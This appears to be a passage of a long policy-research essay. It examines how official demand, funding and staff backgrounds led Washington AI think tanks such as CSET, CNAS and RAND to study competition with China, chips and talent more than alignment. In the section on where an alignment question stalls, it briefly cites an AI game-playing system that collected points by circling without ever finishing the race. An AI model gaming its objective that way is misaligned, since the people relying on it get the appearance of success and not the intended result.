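The NSCAI, a temporary commission Congress had created to advise it on AI, closed on October 1, 2021. The same month, its chair, Eric Schmidt, and its staff director, Ylli Bajraktari, opened the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded organization with the same stated goals. This made their part of the commission's work permanent without another law. They modeled SCSP on a 1950s Rockefeller project that had studied American strategy in the Cold War.

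SCSP warned in 2022 that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the contest. It also recommended "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI, in contrast to the European Union's. The AI Now Institute calls SCSP a lobbying organization. That label reflects AI Now's own view of the industry, but SCSP's continuity with the NSCAI in leaders and goals is documented. AI Now also credits the NSCAI with calling the concentration of AI in a few big companies a threat to competitiveness, which the commission would probably have left out if it had spoken only for those companies.

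Researchers also moved into government. Jason Matheny, who had founded and run CSET, went to the White House in 2021, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had both worked at CSET. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, traces the key work on the October 2022 chip export controls to this group. By then Matheny had become president of RAND, the largest of the organizations that, like CSET, supplied research to officials. He had held these three jobs, and advised Congress as a commissioner, within about four years.

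Former researchers in such posts can ask their old colleagues for what they need. Toner has described how CSET worked closely with the Biden administration on restricting American investment in China, though she didn't say that any of the officials were CSET alumni. Having CSET alumni in the White House probably affected which researchers officials listened to.

Their effect is harder to establish. CSET was writing about controls on semiconductor exports in 2020, two years before the government imposed them. But the controls were meant to help the United States stay ahead of China, and officials had been asking how to do that before CSET existed. A technology adviser at the National Security Council would also have to deal with China, whatever they had studied before.

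The researchers may have had more influence on what the race was about. After ChatGPT came out, key officials began to worry about AGI. According to Transformer, three ideas spread among them: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Much of this vocabulary had come from people who studied the dangers of advanced AI, and Matheny had once researched threats to human survival at Oxford. In Washington, the same ideas became reasons to keep China from building AGI first. Amodei made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay, which described a strategy for a group of democracies to advance quickly and deny key chips to their rivals. He credited the strategy to a RAND draft.

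*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes a January 2025 account by Axios reporters of their private conversations with Biden's senior officials. According to the reporters, the officials talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but every conversation returned to China, and the officials calculated each move and each risk to keep China from winning. Journalists' summaries of background talks are imprecise, and this one was published as the administration was leaving office. If it is roughly right, though, people who knew the arguments about AI risk were working for an administration that put China first.

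### If researchers helped to create the demand

The claim about demand assumes that research centers did not shape officials' questions. That is reasonable for CSET's first two years, since officials had settled on competition with China before the center opened and its researchers had not yet taken jobs in the White House. Even then, the center and the government were not fully separate, because Matheny sat on the NSCAI while he was setting up CSET.

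After 2021 it is much harder to separate the people who request research from the people who produce it. If a White House official who used to work at CSET asks for a study of Chinese AI and CSET writes one, the official may have learned to ask that question at CSET. Counting such cases as research produced by government demand would overstate the government's influence and understate CSET's. The same problem affects requests about safety, since Gladstone AI had helped create the demand for its own study of catastrophic risk.

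So research centers could influence official demand, at least in the later period. Centers with friends in government could have encouraged officials to ask more questions about alignment, which would make those centers partly responsible for its neglect. But no researcher could have persuaded the intelligence agencies to stop asking about foreign countries.

Some of what looks like official demand may have started with companies. Jacob Helberg, the US-China commissioner who said that China was racing toward AGI, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the government. He endorsed a government program to build AGI in his official role. If companies did create some of this demand, research centers that responded to it would have been responding to those companies without knowing it.

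### Whether China still comes first

By late 2025, Toner doubted that competition with China was still the main goal of American security policy. She thought neither of two camps in Trump's coalition cared much about competing, since technology executives wanted to sell to China and populists would rather slow AI down. She said the AI industry was using the race to justify everything from faster data center permits to avoiding regulation, and she wasn't sure what would happen if those arguments stopped persuading people.

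The administration's decisions on chips give her doubt some support. In July 2025, it released an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on the cover. Around the same time, it decided to let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China, which angered many national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Until January 2026, the government refused by default to license exports to China of more powerful chips, up to the class of Nvidia's H200. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that a new rule that month replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

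The administration still wants to compete with China but has redefined what winning means. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning would mean a world that runs on American technology, not China's. On that view, selling chips to Chinese companies can count as a success, whereas the Biden administration saw it as helping a rival reach AGI. Officials who think this way have less use for studies of how to slow China down and more use for studies of which countries buy whose models. Transformer also cited a report in May 2026 that the two governments were considering formal talks on AI.

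Congress has moved less than the White House. In an American Enterprise Institute article, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Rosen (2026) described the April hearing on Chinese theft of American AI as part of a contest that could decide the future of global innovation. The difference between the two branches may eventually help test the claim about government demand. If research centers keep studying how to contain China after the White House loses interest, executive demand can't be the whole reason, though they could still be writing for Congress.

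## How research centers turn official questions into projects

Open Philanthropy gave CSET a $55 million founding grant in January 2019, partly because it thought officials cared too much about technological superiority. It hoped better advice would make them take accidents more seriously, but CSET then chose many of its topics by listening to those officials.

### What the founding grant was for

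Open Philanthropy expected that if AI kept improving quickly, people would demand government action more often. A large spending decision or a new rule could greatly affect how dangerous AI became, but in 2019 it was hard to foresee which details would matter. The foundation therefore paid CSET to be a source of good advice that officials could use for years, rather than to campaign for a particular policy.

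The foundation worried most about accidents and "emergent effects", a term *Technology Roulette* uses for results of a whole system that can't be found in any single part. Danzig gave the First World War as an example, and the foundation cited arms races and first strikes by countries that feared losing their weapons if they waited. It put much of its confidence in Matheny, whom defense and intelligence leaders respected and whom it described as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies".

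The foundation also listed its reservations. Useful advice might not be possible yet, because people understood the risks of advanced AI poorly. CSET might draw attention to AI as a security issue and prompt premature regulation, which could do harm. The plan depended heavily on Matheny, and the foundation said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. New organizations also usually run into unforeseen problems.

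Open Philanthropy did not list the risk that CSET would take up the question of superiority to be useful to officials who cared about it. A risk it did list, that Matheny would leave, came true in February 2021, when he went to the White House. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million the month before, and that August it added $38.9 million over three years, particularly for work on security and AI.

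By then Open Philanthropy had explained its priorities more fully in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020 and written by Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the first grant. The foundation aimed to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But Muehlhauser wrote that much of the money would go to work on more immediate problems, "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI", as long as the work had a decent chance of eventually helping with that aim.

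Muehlhauser thought it understandable that few people in AI governance shared the foundation's main concern, since it was speculative and beyond what most organizations plan for. He gave the CSET grant as an example of paying for better advice on issues such as "great power technology competition". So the foundation already saw competition as part of what it was paying for, which makes it hard to argue that CSET simply strayed from its donor's purpose.

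He also said the foundation was wary of more direct goals, such as tighter regulation, because it often couldn't tell whether reaching them would be good or bad. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, each with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The first otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. The second also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which reduces its expected value to 40 − 20 = 20 units, so it would need a much larger potential benefit to match the first.

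On this reasoning, paying for general advice looks safer than lobbying for a rule. But advice can also backfire, because a center that helps officials stay ahead of China might encourage the arms race its donor feared. The calculation would then have to include that harm.

### How CSET chose its topics

Toner said in her 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris that many of CSET's topics were "driven by what we're hearing" from policymakers, often about China.

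CSET had chosen AI as its focus in a similar way. Its founders looked for a technology that officials wanted to hear more about and that was likely to have large effects within a few years. They considered biotechnology but thought the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was already covering it well. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons were possibilities for later. Toner said CSET could move to another technology if AI lost its relevance the way blockchain had.

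Most of CSET's work was to be projects lasting several months, with some quick answers for particular agencies. In the longer projects, officials' interests suggested the topic, but CSET chose the framing and the exact question, which left it considerable freedom. If officials asked about Chinese military AI, for example, a researcher could count contracts or study how Chinese officers test a system before they trust it. Both projects would address the officials' interest, but the second would also be about safety.

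CSET also chose some subjects before officials showed much interest in them. In a report on its first three years, CSET said it had made advanced chips a priority from the beginning, when there was very little research on what they meant for national security. It credited this early start to its freedom to pick topics and stay with them for several years. It later published more than ten analyses of the chip supply chain, and some of its recommendations became part of the CHIPS for America Act.

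This is good evidence that officials did not dictate the agenda, but weaker evidence that CSET's choice of topic was independent of their concern with competition. Officials hadn't asked about chips, but they had been asking how to stay ahead of China, and chips turned out to be a large part of the answer. One of the main findings was that China still depended on the United States and its allies for chipmaking equipment, and that controls on such equipment would work only if the allies joined in.

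### From a question about talent to a visa proposal

The project on AI talent began with a subject that, in Toner's words, "lots of people wanted to know about". Officials had broad questions about how the United States and China were doing on AI expertise and what the United States could do better. CSET turned these into questions it could answer with numbers: where AI students and researchers were, how they moved between countries, and whether immigration policy affected the moves.

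In September 2019, CSET published a research agenda and its first findings. CSET found that more than half of the computer scientists with graduate degrees working in the United States came from abroad, as did nearly 70% of graduate students in the field. About 80% of people who earned AI-related doctorates at American universities had stayed in the country.

CSET's *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, from the same month, connected these numbers to the law. Zachary Arnold and colleagues used agency data and talked with people who worked in AI and immigration. They concluded that the rules favored large companies and made it hard for foreign workers to change jobs or start businesses. They also found that visa restrictions meant to prevent technology theft were doing serious harm, and asked Congress and the agencies to review them.

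CSET then collected data that nobody else had compiled. To study whether foreign graduates stay in the United States, Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET gathered the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates and analyzed 43,000 immigration records. About 90% of the international graduates took a job in the United States after finishing, and more than 80% stayed at least five years. Chinese graduates were among the most likely to stay, at over 90%. Of the graduates who left, fewer than 20% went to China. These figures imply that fewer than about 4% of all the international graduates moved to China within five years.

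Officials considering limits on Chinese students could use that number directly. Broad limits would deprive the country of many researchers who would have stayed, in order to stop a few who would have left. Officials' interest had determined the question but not the answer. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommended narrower measures, such as a task force to coordinate agencies and more use of public sources to track foreign recruitment programs.

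CSET then looked for changes that someone in government could make. Toner said that even a small immigration bill tends to grow into comprehensive reform, which nobody in Congress wants to deal with, so the researchers focused on what agencies could do on their own, such as adjusting the H-1B visa for skilled workers and the green card process. Toner wanted an overworked official to be able to read the paper and pick out three things to do. The researchers also proposed larger reforms, including an exemption from the caps on green cards for graduates in high demand. One estimate put the green card wait for an Indian graduate with an AI doctorate at about 50 years without reform.

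Toner said a published paper gave CSET "a good excuse to get in touch with people" in government and gave those people a reason to invite its researchers in. CSET sent the Department of Homeland Security a formal response on student visas. Tina Huang, an analyst who had written about immigration and AI talent, worked in a congressional office through a CSET fellowship. The center also kept adding data, and its *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* presented survey answers from graduates of the 20 leading American AI programs.

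CSET later wrote that both the Trump and Biden administrations had taken up its work on talent, and gave the example of a June 2021 White House report on supply chains that extensively cited CSET's research on chip workers. The citations show that officials read the research, but not that they changed a visa rule because of it.

### Where an alignment question stalls

Suppose a CSET researcher in 2019 had instead proposed a project on how the government could tell whether a much more capable AI system was pursuing a goal its developers had not intended. The table compares the two projects at each step.

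| Step | AI talent | Alignment of advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | Many officials, and the US-China commission | No office that Toner mentioned |
| What could they decide? | Visa rules, green card procedures, screening of researchers | Research funding, perhaps; there was no such system to buy or license |
| What data exist? | Career histories, immigration records, surveys | Laboratory examples from simple systems |
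| What could the center propose? | Changes to particular visas | More research, or standards that nobody yet knew how to write |

The alignment project would have stalled at the first step because no official wanted an answer. Toner said that Washington had "a healthy skepticism" about AI systems with general reasoning, the subject she had placed outside CSET's work. The researcher would first have had to find an official and explain the problem, as Gladstone AI later did at the State Department.

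The agencies that fund science were at least one plausible audience for a study of alignment. Before CSET, Matheny had co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 plan for federal AI research, according to Georgetown University. That plan listed long-term safety and "value alignment" among the subjects that needed research, so the agencies had a reason to ask about alignment and had to decide how much to spend on it. A study for them would have looked less like the talent project and more like a case for a research budget, which a think tank can also write.

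Data would have been the next difficulty, because the small examples researchers already had gave officials little basis for judging systems that didn't yet exist. In 2016, for example, OpenAI described an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing video game by circling to collect points without ever finishing the race. It had the same fault as the maintenance scheduler that postpones inspections.

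CSET's data team worked with scientific papers, patents, job advertisements and résumés. These records can show how many people study alignment and in which countries they work, but not whether a particular system is aligned. CSET has since used its map of scientific literature to examine progress in AI safety research. A center with these tools can more easily study which country publishes more about safety than whether the safety methods work, and comparing countries' publications is close to competitiveness analysis.

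One related question did become a project. NIST had a decision to make about AI standards and asked the public for advice, and CSET responded by proposing a national test bed and technical standards on safety. The test bed would have supplied some of the missing data. Toner said that standards would help people know whether AI systems are "reliably going to do what we want them to do", which is close to a definition of alignment.

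The two questions differed mainly in their time frame. NIST wanted to know about products that agencies and companies might soon use, while the alignment project concerned systems that might be decades away or might never arrive. CSET's way of choosing topics allowed safety research but disfavored problems that no official would have to decide about soon.

### Why unpaid demand can steer a center

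CSET had enough money to ignore officials for several years. A Georgetown account of the 2021 grant, published by CSET, said the center could sustain itself through 2025. CSET still had reasons to follow what officials wanted, because it used their attention to show that it was succeeding.

By May 2020, about 15 months after its public launch, CSET had given policymakers 200 briefings, or roughly three a week. It didn't publish its fiftieth piece of analysis until that September, so it had given at least four briefings for every paper. After three years, it reported a dozen invitations to testify and more than 470 media mentions, and said Congress had requested its advice on parts of three laws. CSET's *2023 Annual Report* counted more than 300 briefings, eight testimonies and over 600 engagements with decision-makers in one year. The *2024 Annual Report* again mentioned hundreds of briefings,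 along with more than 80 publications.

Each of these measures depends on interest from government, since a committee has to send the invitation and an official has to make time for the briefing. A paper on alignment might be correct and important but add nothing to the count if no office wanted to discuss it. The measures also cannot capture accidents that good advice prevented.

A donor who pays for better-informed officials will want to know whether officials are listening, so a center has a reason to value briefings even when the donor would also welcome research nobody had asked for. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to CSET, it listed the center's founding goals, which included briefings tailored to policymakers and training people for policy posts. CSET reported after three years that 19 former staff members and students had gone into public service. An analyst who hopes to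 follow them has a reason to learn the subjects that government offices work on, though this is a guess about motives, which nobody has measured.

Under these measures, a briefing on loss of control would count as much as one on Chinese chips if an official asked for it. The measures strengthen whatever interests officials already have, and in CSET's early years officials were largely interested in China.

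The numbers are also weak evidence of how much CSET influenced Congress. Congressional staff consult many people about the same bill, and CSET can't show what the three laws would have looked like without its advice. This matters less for the claim about demand, because the hope of influencing Congress could affect what CSET's researchers worked on even if the center had no influence.

The need to raise money may now give CSET another reason to take up officials' questions. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the year's largest donors as Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, each giving at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and the defense contractor Leidos and the chipmaker Nvidia gave smaller amounts. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is not on the list, but the list covers only gifts made in 2025, so CSET may still have money from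 its earlier gifts. A center that has to raise money from many donors every year will probably need its record of briefings and citations more than it did when one foundation paid for nearly everything.

### The case for answering the questions officials ask

The simplest good reason for CSET to work this way was that officials needed the help. Toner described people with decisions to make and no time to compare their options. She expected CSET's value to come from having months to find out how things stood and what a particular office could do about it, rather than from brilliant new ideas. A study of alignment that no official had requested might have been more original, but it would not have helped anyone make a decision that year.

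Research on a question about China can also lead to a less alarming answer. In 2019, people in Washington were repeating an estimate that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research. CSET examined the evidence and concluded that the figure was probably about ten times too high, and the White House later cited its analysis. Mark Lewis, a former Pentagon research chief, said people in department meetings used CSET's work to argue that China was "not 10 feet tall". If fear of falling behind makes governments careless, a more accurate estimate of Chinese spending may reduce the danger a little, even though the study never mentions safety.

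This benefit depends on what the evidence shows. CSET's specialists on Chinese technology have more recently warned that China is aggressively pursuing AGI, and its research on Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Careful research can raise fears as well as calm them, and CSET has said it aims to do both.

The strongest argument for answering officials' questions is that a center that has been right about visas and chips will have their trust when a harder question comes up, and can then raise the dangers its founders had in mind. Toner gave an example from Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson. In Caro's account, Robert Kennedy had a large influence during the Cuban Missile Crisis because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room did, but he could have that influence only because he was already there.

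Toner called the example grandiose. She said that someone who prepares for such a moment will most likely never get one, and may spend a career on less important work. An organization takes the same risk and faces a problem that a single adviser does not, because every study of who is ahead helps to keep that question at the center of the discussion. Nobody can say how much influence CSET has built up, and it might lose some by bringing officials a warning they don't want.

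CSET has begun to use some of the trust it has built up, but if that trust was meant for work on alignment, most of it is still unused. After its 2025 workshop on using AI to automate AI research, CSET published a report, saying that this groundwork would let it advise policymakers as such automation grows. Its priorities for 2026 include more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI, but Toner listed that last, after research on the American and Chinese technology industries, military adoption of AI and a new tool for mapping science. CSET's first spring symposium, in 2025, was called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition".

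### The question at other centers

Open Philanthropy also paid for AI governance work at the three other centers. Its 2020 list includes grants to CSIS, to RAND for research by Andrew Lohn, and to CNAS for work by Danzig and by Paul Scharre. All four centers therefore received funding from a donor worried about catastrophe but still did much of their work on national strength.

RAND differs most from CSET because sponsors commission much of its research. The AI unit at CSIS is more like CSET and mostly depends on officials choosing to listen. CNAS tends to start from a national goal and ask what would achieve it. Its plan for American leadership in AI (CNAS, 2019) recommended raising federal spending on AI research to $25 billion a year by 2025, and gave safety as one reason for the United States to lead in setting standards. *Sharper* (2026), a CNAS collection from this September, still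 presents AI as a contest for global leadership, though the first report it features is about AGI.

Some analysts accept the official question of who is winning the AI race and then change it. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND argued that the United States was in at least five AI races with China. Four were over innovation, military and intelligence use, adoption in the economy, and influence over the world's AI systems. The fifth was a race to the bottom, and they urged narrow cooperation with China on safety. Officials who ask who is winning will recognize the first four subjects, which may lead them to consider the fifth.

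Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan, rejected the question more openly in a 2023 essay. They reported that one of the questions Washington officials asked them most often was who was winning the AI race between the United States and China. Their answer, which Transformer quotes, was "Artificial intelligence is winning", and they added that nobody was ready for the results. Foreign Policy, which published the essay, summarized their preferred question as how the United States could make catastrophic AI accidents less likely in its dealings with China.

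Cuéllar and Sheehan's remark is the most direct testimony about what officials ask, but it comes from two people, one of whom specializes in Chinese AI, and officials who wanted to know about alignment might have asked someone else. The remark also doesn't show that officials' questions determine researchers' conclusions, since Cuéllar and Sheehan used it to argue for work on accidents.

Carnegie's research has still been useful to people asking the original question. In his April 2026 testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Chan wrote that Chinese researchers had grown to as much as half of the total at a leading AI conference in 2022. He used this to argue that Chinese laboratories were innovating and not only copying. His chart came from a Carnegie study by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of whether top Chinese AI researchers had stayed in the United States. CSET had taken up much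 the same question in 2019.

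## How staff from China studies, intelligence and defense shape the work

A researcher who reads Chinese can start work on Chinese laboratories immediately, but work on alignment needs someone who understands how AI systems learn. CSET had few such people at the start, and would have struggled to answer if officials had asked about alignment. In July 2019, with its first China projects under way, it was still looking for a full-time specialist in machine learning, the technique behind nearly all modern AI.

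### CSET's founding team

Open Philanthropy gave short biographies of eight founding team members when it explained its grant. The table counts each person under every field of work their biography mentions, so some people appear more than once.

| Field | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4 | Jason Matheny, Dewey Murdick, William Hannas, Jamie Baker |
| Defense | 3 | Michael Sulmeyer, Jamie Baker, Tessa Baker |
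| China studies | 2 | William Hannas, Helen Toner |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | Ben Buchanan, Michael Sulmeyer |
| Data science | 1 | Dewey Murdick |
| Machine learning as a main field | 0 | None |

The team had more experience in national security than in China, and some of these entries describe people's backgrounds generously. Jamie Baker was a judge on the military's highest appeals court who had also served on an intelligence advisory board, and Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had advised Pentagon offices as a consultant. Murdick had led some machine learning research at a philanthropy, but his specialty was using data to measure science. Only Hannas had spent a career working on China. Toner had lived in Beijing for nine months and told Wiblin and Harris that she was "in no way qualified" to call herself an expert on the country.

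Open Philanthropy seems to have wanted a team with security backgrounds, and it expected the team to give "safety-conscious advice". On this view, people with security careers were the best people to warn officials about AI accidents, because officials would listen to them.

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, has a theory that fits the staffing claim better. He told Toner on the show that CSET exists only because of Matheny, and that the funders had not considered the security risks of Chinese AI until someone they trusted persuaded them to. If so, Matheny, who came from the intelligence world, brought China to the attention of a donor that cared about catastrophe. But Schneider had spent years trying to interest people in competition with China, and Open Philanthropy gave quite different reasons for the grant.

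### Whom CSET wanted to hire

CSET's most common opening in 2019 was for research fellows with a graduate degree and a couple of years of research experience. "We love getting people from security studies backgrounds," said Toner, who was about to start a master's degree in that field. She also welcomed economists, lawyers and historians. Ideal candidates were interested in national security policy and willing to think technically, but they needed only a casual knowledge of AI.

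She valued government experience highly, saying that people who had worked in an agency and seen how it operated approached problems differently. She hoped CSET's fellows would later take government jobs.

CSET wanted a machine learning specialist who was "really deep in the foundations" of the field to advise its other researchers. Until it found one, it relied partly on two outside fellows at leading AI laboratories to catch its mistakes. An adviser who checks drafts has less influence over the agenda than a fellow who leads projects, so even hiring one quickly might not have led to much research on alignment.

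Part of the imbalance came from a shortage of candidates. Toner said very few people understood both machine learning and policy, and CSET intended to train more.

### CSET and CNAS staff today

CSET says it grew from two people to more than 60 full-time employees by its fifth year. CSET's *Our Team* currently lists 56 people, including nonresident fellows. It gives almost no career histories, so readers can count staff by subject but not by background. Based only on titles and one-line descriptions, four people work on cybersecurity and AI, three on the AI workforce, two on China, two on military or national security uses of AI, two on biotechnology and one on AI standards and testing. No entry mentions alignment, AGI or frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Eleven people have titles in data, software or machine learning.

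This rule misses a lot of people. Sam Bresnick, for example, helped write CSET's study of Chinese military contracts, but his entry describes him only as a research fellow. Toner told ChinaTalk that the center had China specialists "woven throughout" the team. Researchers who work on AI safety could be just as hard to identify.

Job titles are a poor guide to the China focus of CNAS's Technology & National Security program. The program lists 33 people, of whom 22 are adjuncts, a title usually given to people with a main job elsewhere. Two are AI policy researchers and one works on AI security and stability. Nobody has China in their title, but the program's stated purpose is to help American and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage" the competition with China. New researchers therefore know the main question before they choose a project, whatever their training.

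The CNAS adjuncts include Robert Ashley, a retired lieutenant general, and Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs. Pablo Chavez is on both centers' lists, which suggests the two recruit from some of the same circles.

Staff members' careers show their links to government more clearly than their titles do. According to CNAS (2017), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, took over the CNAS program in 2017 from Ben FitzGerald, who had left to join the majority staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Martijn Rasser worked on foreign emerging technologies at the CIA and advised the office of the defense secretary before becoming a senior fellow in the program, according to a speaker biography from the chip industry association SEMI.

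### How a background steers research

Most simply, a researcher's background affects how long a paper takes. Someone who has spent years reading Chinese technical plans can find the relevant one in an afternoon and judge whether it is serious, but might need a year or more of study before testing whether an AI system had learned the wrong goal. A director with a fixed budget will therefore get more papers from that person on China than on alignment, even without deciding that alignment matters less.

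Toner said in 2019 that the intelligence agencies had perhaps overlooked valuable material on AI because it was public. This gave CSET's founders another reason to use the skills of former intelligence analysts, who would know which public sources the agencies neglected and how to present findings to them.

Former officials also stay in touch with old colleagues, who tell them what their offices are worried about. When a program director joins the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, the program's researchers have a friend there who knows whom to call, and their conversations will mostly be about military issues.

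Professions also differ in what they count as evidence. An intelligence analyst typically uses documents and intercepted or observed activity to judge what a foreign organization can do and what it plans. In 2019, a careful analyst might have set AI alignment aside because it offered little evidence of that kind. This explanation has limits, because intelligence agencies often warn of attacks that haven't happened, and defense planners prepare for wars that may never happen.

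Many analysts hope for a government job, and some of those jobs require a security clearance. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that one of the biggest concerns in a clearance application is close, continuing contact with people from certain countries. She hoped that someone could live in China to learn about it and then not keep in touch with the people they had met. She guessed that the government had struck the wrong balance, since many of its China specialists had spent little time there.

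Such rules favor people who study China through documents, and they discourage friendships with Chinese scientists that would help in arranging cooperation on AI safety. They don't penalize alignment research, so they can explain the limited contact with Chinese researchers better than the neglect of alignment.

Staff who arrive without a security background can learn some of the same habits at work. CSET's in-house training includes sessions called "Policy 101" and "Military 101", along with workshops on writing and data.

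### The argument about habit

In *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed* (2018), the security scholar Patrick Porter tried to explain why the United States had kept pursuing "primacy", or unrivaled dominance, through the Iraq war and the 2008 financial crisis. He attributes this to habit, according to *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article. Foreign policy experts move between government, think tanks and universities and treat American dominance as obviously good. They argue about how to maintain it but rarely question the goal itself.

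According to Porter, a president who wants a different strategy has a staffing problem. Experienced appointees will defend the existing strategy, inexperienced ones may be incompetent, and a mixture may be incoherent. His main historical case is Bill Clinton, who had promised change and took office just after the Soviet Union collapsed. Clinton's administration nevertheless kept much larger military forces than Porter thought the country needed and decided to enlarge NATO after little debate.

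*Why Washington Doesn't Debate Grand Strategy* (Friedman and Logan, 2016) compares think tank analysts to passengers who study the map for the best route but never question the destination. It attributes this to money, hopes of a government appointment, the wish to seem relevant, and the discomfort of disagreeing with peers.

For example, officials planning the 2009 troop increase in Afghanistan consulted Rory Stewart, an expert on the country who opposed the increase. Stewart said it was as if they had told him they were going to drive off a cliff and asked only whether to wear a seatbelt. He told them they might as well, and they could then say they had consulted him.

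The argument predicts that analysts from these fields will ask how the United States can stay ahead in AI, but not whether trying to stay ahead makes accidents more likely. CSET's early studies of talent and chips fit this prediction. Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, gave it some support in 2019 when she said that the country would do better to think about its interests than its supremacy, and that discussing this in Washington was still "a little bit heretical." But she said so in public while holding that job, so the habit of avoiding such questions can't have been very strict.

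Porter's critics answered him in a 2019 exchange in the same journal (Feaver, Brands and colleagues, *Correspondence*). Hal Brands, Peter Feaver and William Inboden then defended the establishment more generally in Foreign Affairs. In the passage reprinted by the LBJ School (2020), they called it more open-minded and accountable than its critics say, and a store of professional wisdom that is dangerous for governments to ignore. Responsible Statecraft responded with *'The Blob' strikes back, and misses* (2020), using critics' nickname for the establishment. The article accepted that experts disagree over whether to negotiate with Iran or pressure it, but argued that nearly all of them assume America should dominate the region.

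Raphael Cohen of RAND denied that any such "Blob" exists, in Saunders, Cohen and colleagues (2021), *Forum 26 (2021) on Robert Jervis*. He wrote that RAND's researchers almost never agree about anything and that senior officials disagree too, citing the fierce debates between Colin Powell and Dick Cheney over invading Iraq. Friedman and Logan had cited Powell as evidence for the opposite view because, by one account, he hoped to dissuade the president from war but never actually opposed it. Both descriptions may be accurate, since officials can argue fiercely about a war without any of them opposing it.

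The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose article Cohen was reviewing, raised a problem that matters more for AI research. Jervis criticized two books that blamed American foreign policy failures on liberal ideas or on the establishment. He argued that the United States may simply have behaved as great powers do, and that to show otherwise, one would have to compare what happened with what would have happened under different conditions. The staffing claim has the same weakness, because to show that backgrounds mattered, we would need a center with different people that faced the same officials.

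Gladstone AI's briefings led to the State Department's study of catastrophic risk. This suggests that researchers with other interests could have found other clients, though the briefings produced only one fairly small contract.

### Hannas and the Chinese pursuit of AGI

Before he worked at the CIA, William Hannas taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown and monitored Asian publications for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a government office that translated foreign media. At CSET he has continued to study how China acquires foreign technology and what its scientists are trying to build.

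Hannas took AGI seriously earlier than many people in Washington. In a 2022 report on China's advanced AI research, he and colleagues at CSET identified 30 Chinese institutions working on some part of what they considered a national effort toward general AI, including brain-inspired systems and brain-computer interfaces. They proposed to track this work continuously and alert officials to important developments. In 2025 they described Chinese scientists who doubted that large language models alone would lead to AGI and were trying other routes.

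Analysts study Chinese AI the way an intelligence service studies a foreign weapons program. They read Chinese papers to find out who is working on the technology, where, by what method and how far along they are. An alignment researcher reading the same papers would look for how the scientists planned to keep their systems under control.

Hannas's work is probably the best evidence that staff backgrounds shape the research. Toner described Washington in 2019 as skeptical of AI with general reasoning, so official demand doesn't easily explain why Hannas chose that subject. His training explains the form of his research well. His work also shows that a background in intelligence needn't prevent someone from taking AGI seriously.

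Hannas's research could still be useful for safety. If Chinese laboratories reach AGI by a different route, safety methods designed for language models may not work on their systems, and American researchers would need people like him to tell them so.

### The study of Chinese military contracts

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* uses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. An earlier CSET study used nearly 350 contracts from 2020. The new notices named 1,560 winning organizations. The paper looks closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts and sorts them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors".

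CSET found that state-owned firms and research institutions with long-standing military ties made up 11 of the 15 organizations with the most awards. But it also found many suppliers outside the traditional defense industry. One of them, Tengden, makes a large drone that resembles the American Reaper. Tengden was among the first companies outside state ownership known to have supplied the Chinese military with a complete weapon system.

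A team with language, procurement and data skills does this sort of work well. The work replaced general talk about cooperation between Chinese companies and the military with a list of names that other people can check. An official deciding on sanctions could use the list directly, because most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were not under American sanctions.

The study misses contracts that the Chinese military doesn't publish, and it excludes 1,222 organizations that had won only one contract, nearly four-fifths of the total. Contract notices also can't show whether a system works or does what its operators intend.

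Journalists sometimes drew conclusions that the data didn't support. Defense One (2025) took the lack of sanctions to mean that China was tricking consumers around the world into buying products that strengthen its military. The finding shows only whom Washington had sanctioned, and officials there may have overlooked some companies.

The researchers were more careful. In remarks CSET quoted, Cole McFaul told The Wall Street Journal that the range of technologies pointed to America's "limited ability" to constrain Chinese military modernization. Bresnick listed expanding sanctions as one option, along with investing more at home and preserving limited cooperation with Chinese institutions.

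The project led to another on the same subject. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined the requests that the Chinese military sends to possible suppliers. These included systems that recognize people by their walk, tools for recovering deleted data, and technology for making and detecting deepfakes. Once a team has learned to read Chinese procurement records, another study of them takes less work than a first study of something else.

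### Danzig, Matheny and the warning from inside

Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a defense career leads people away from AI safety. His *Technology Roulette* (2018) has "loss of control" in its subtitle.

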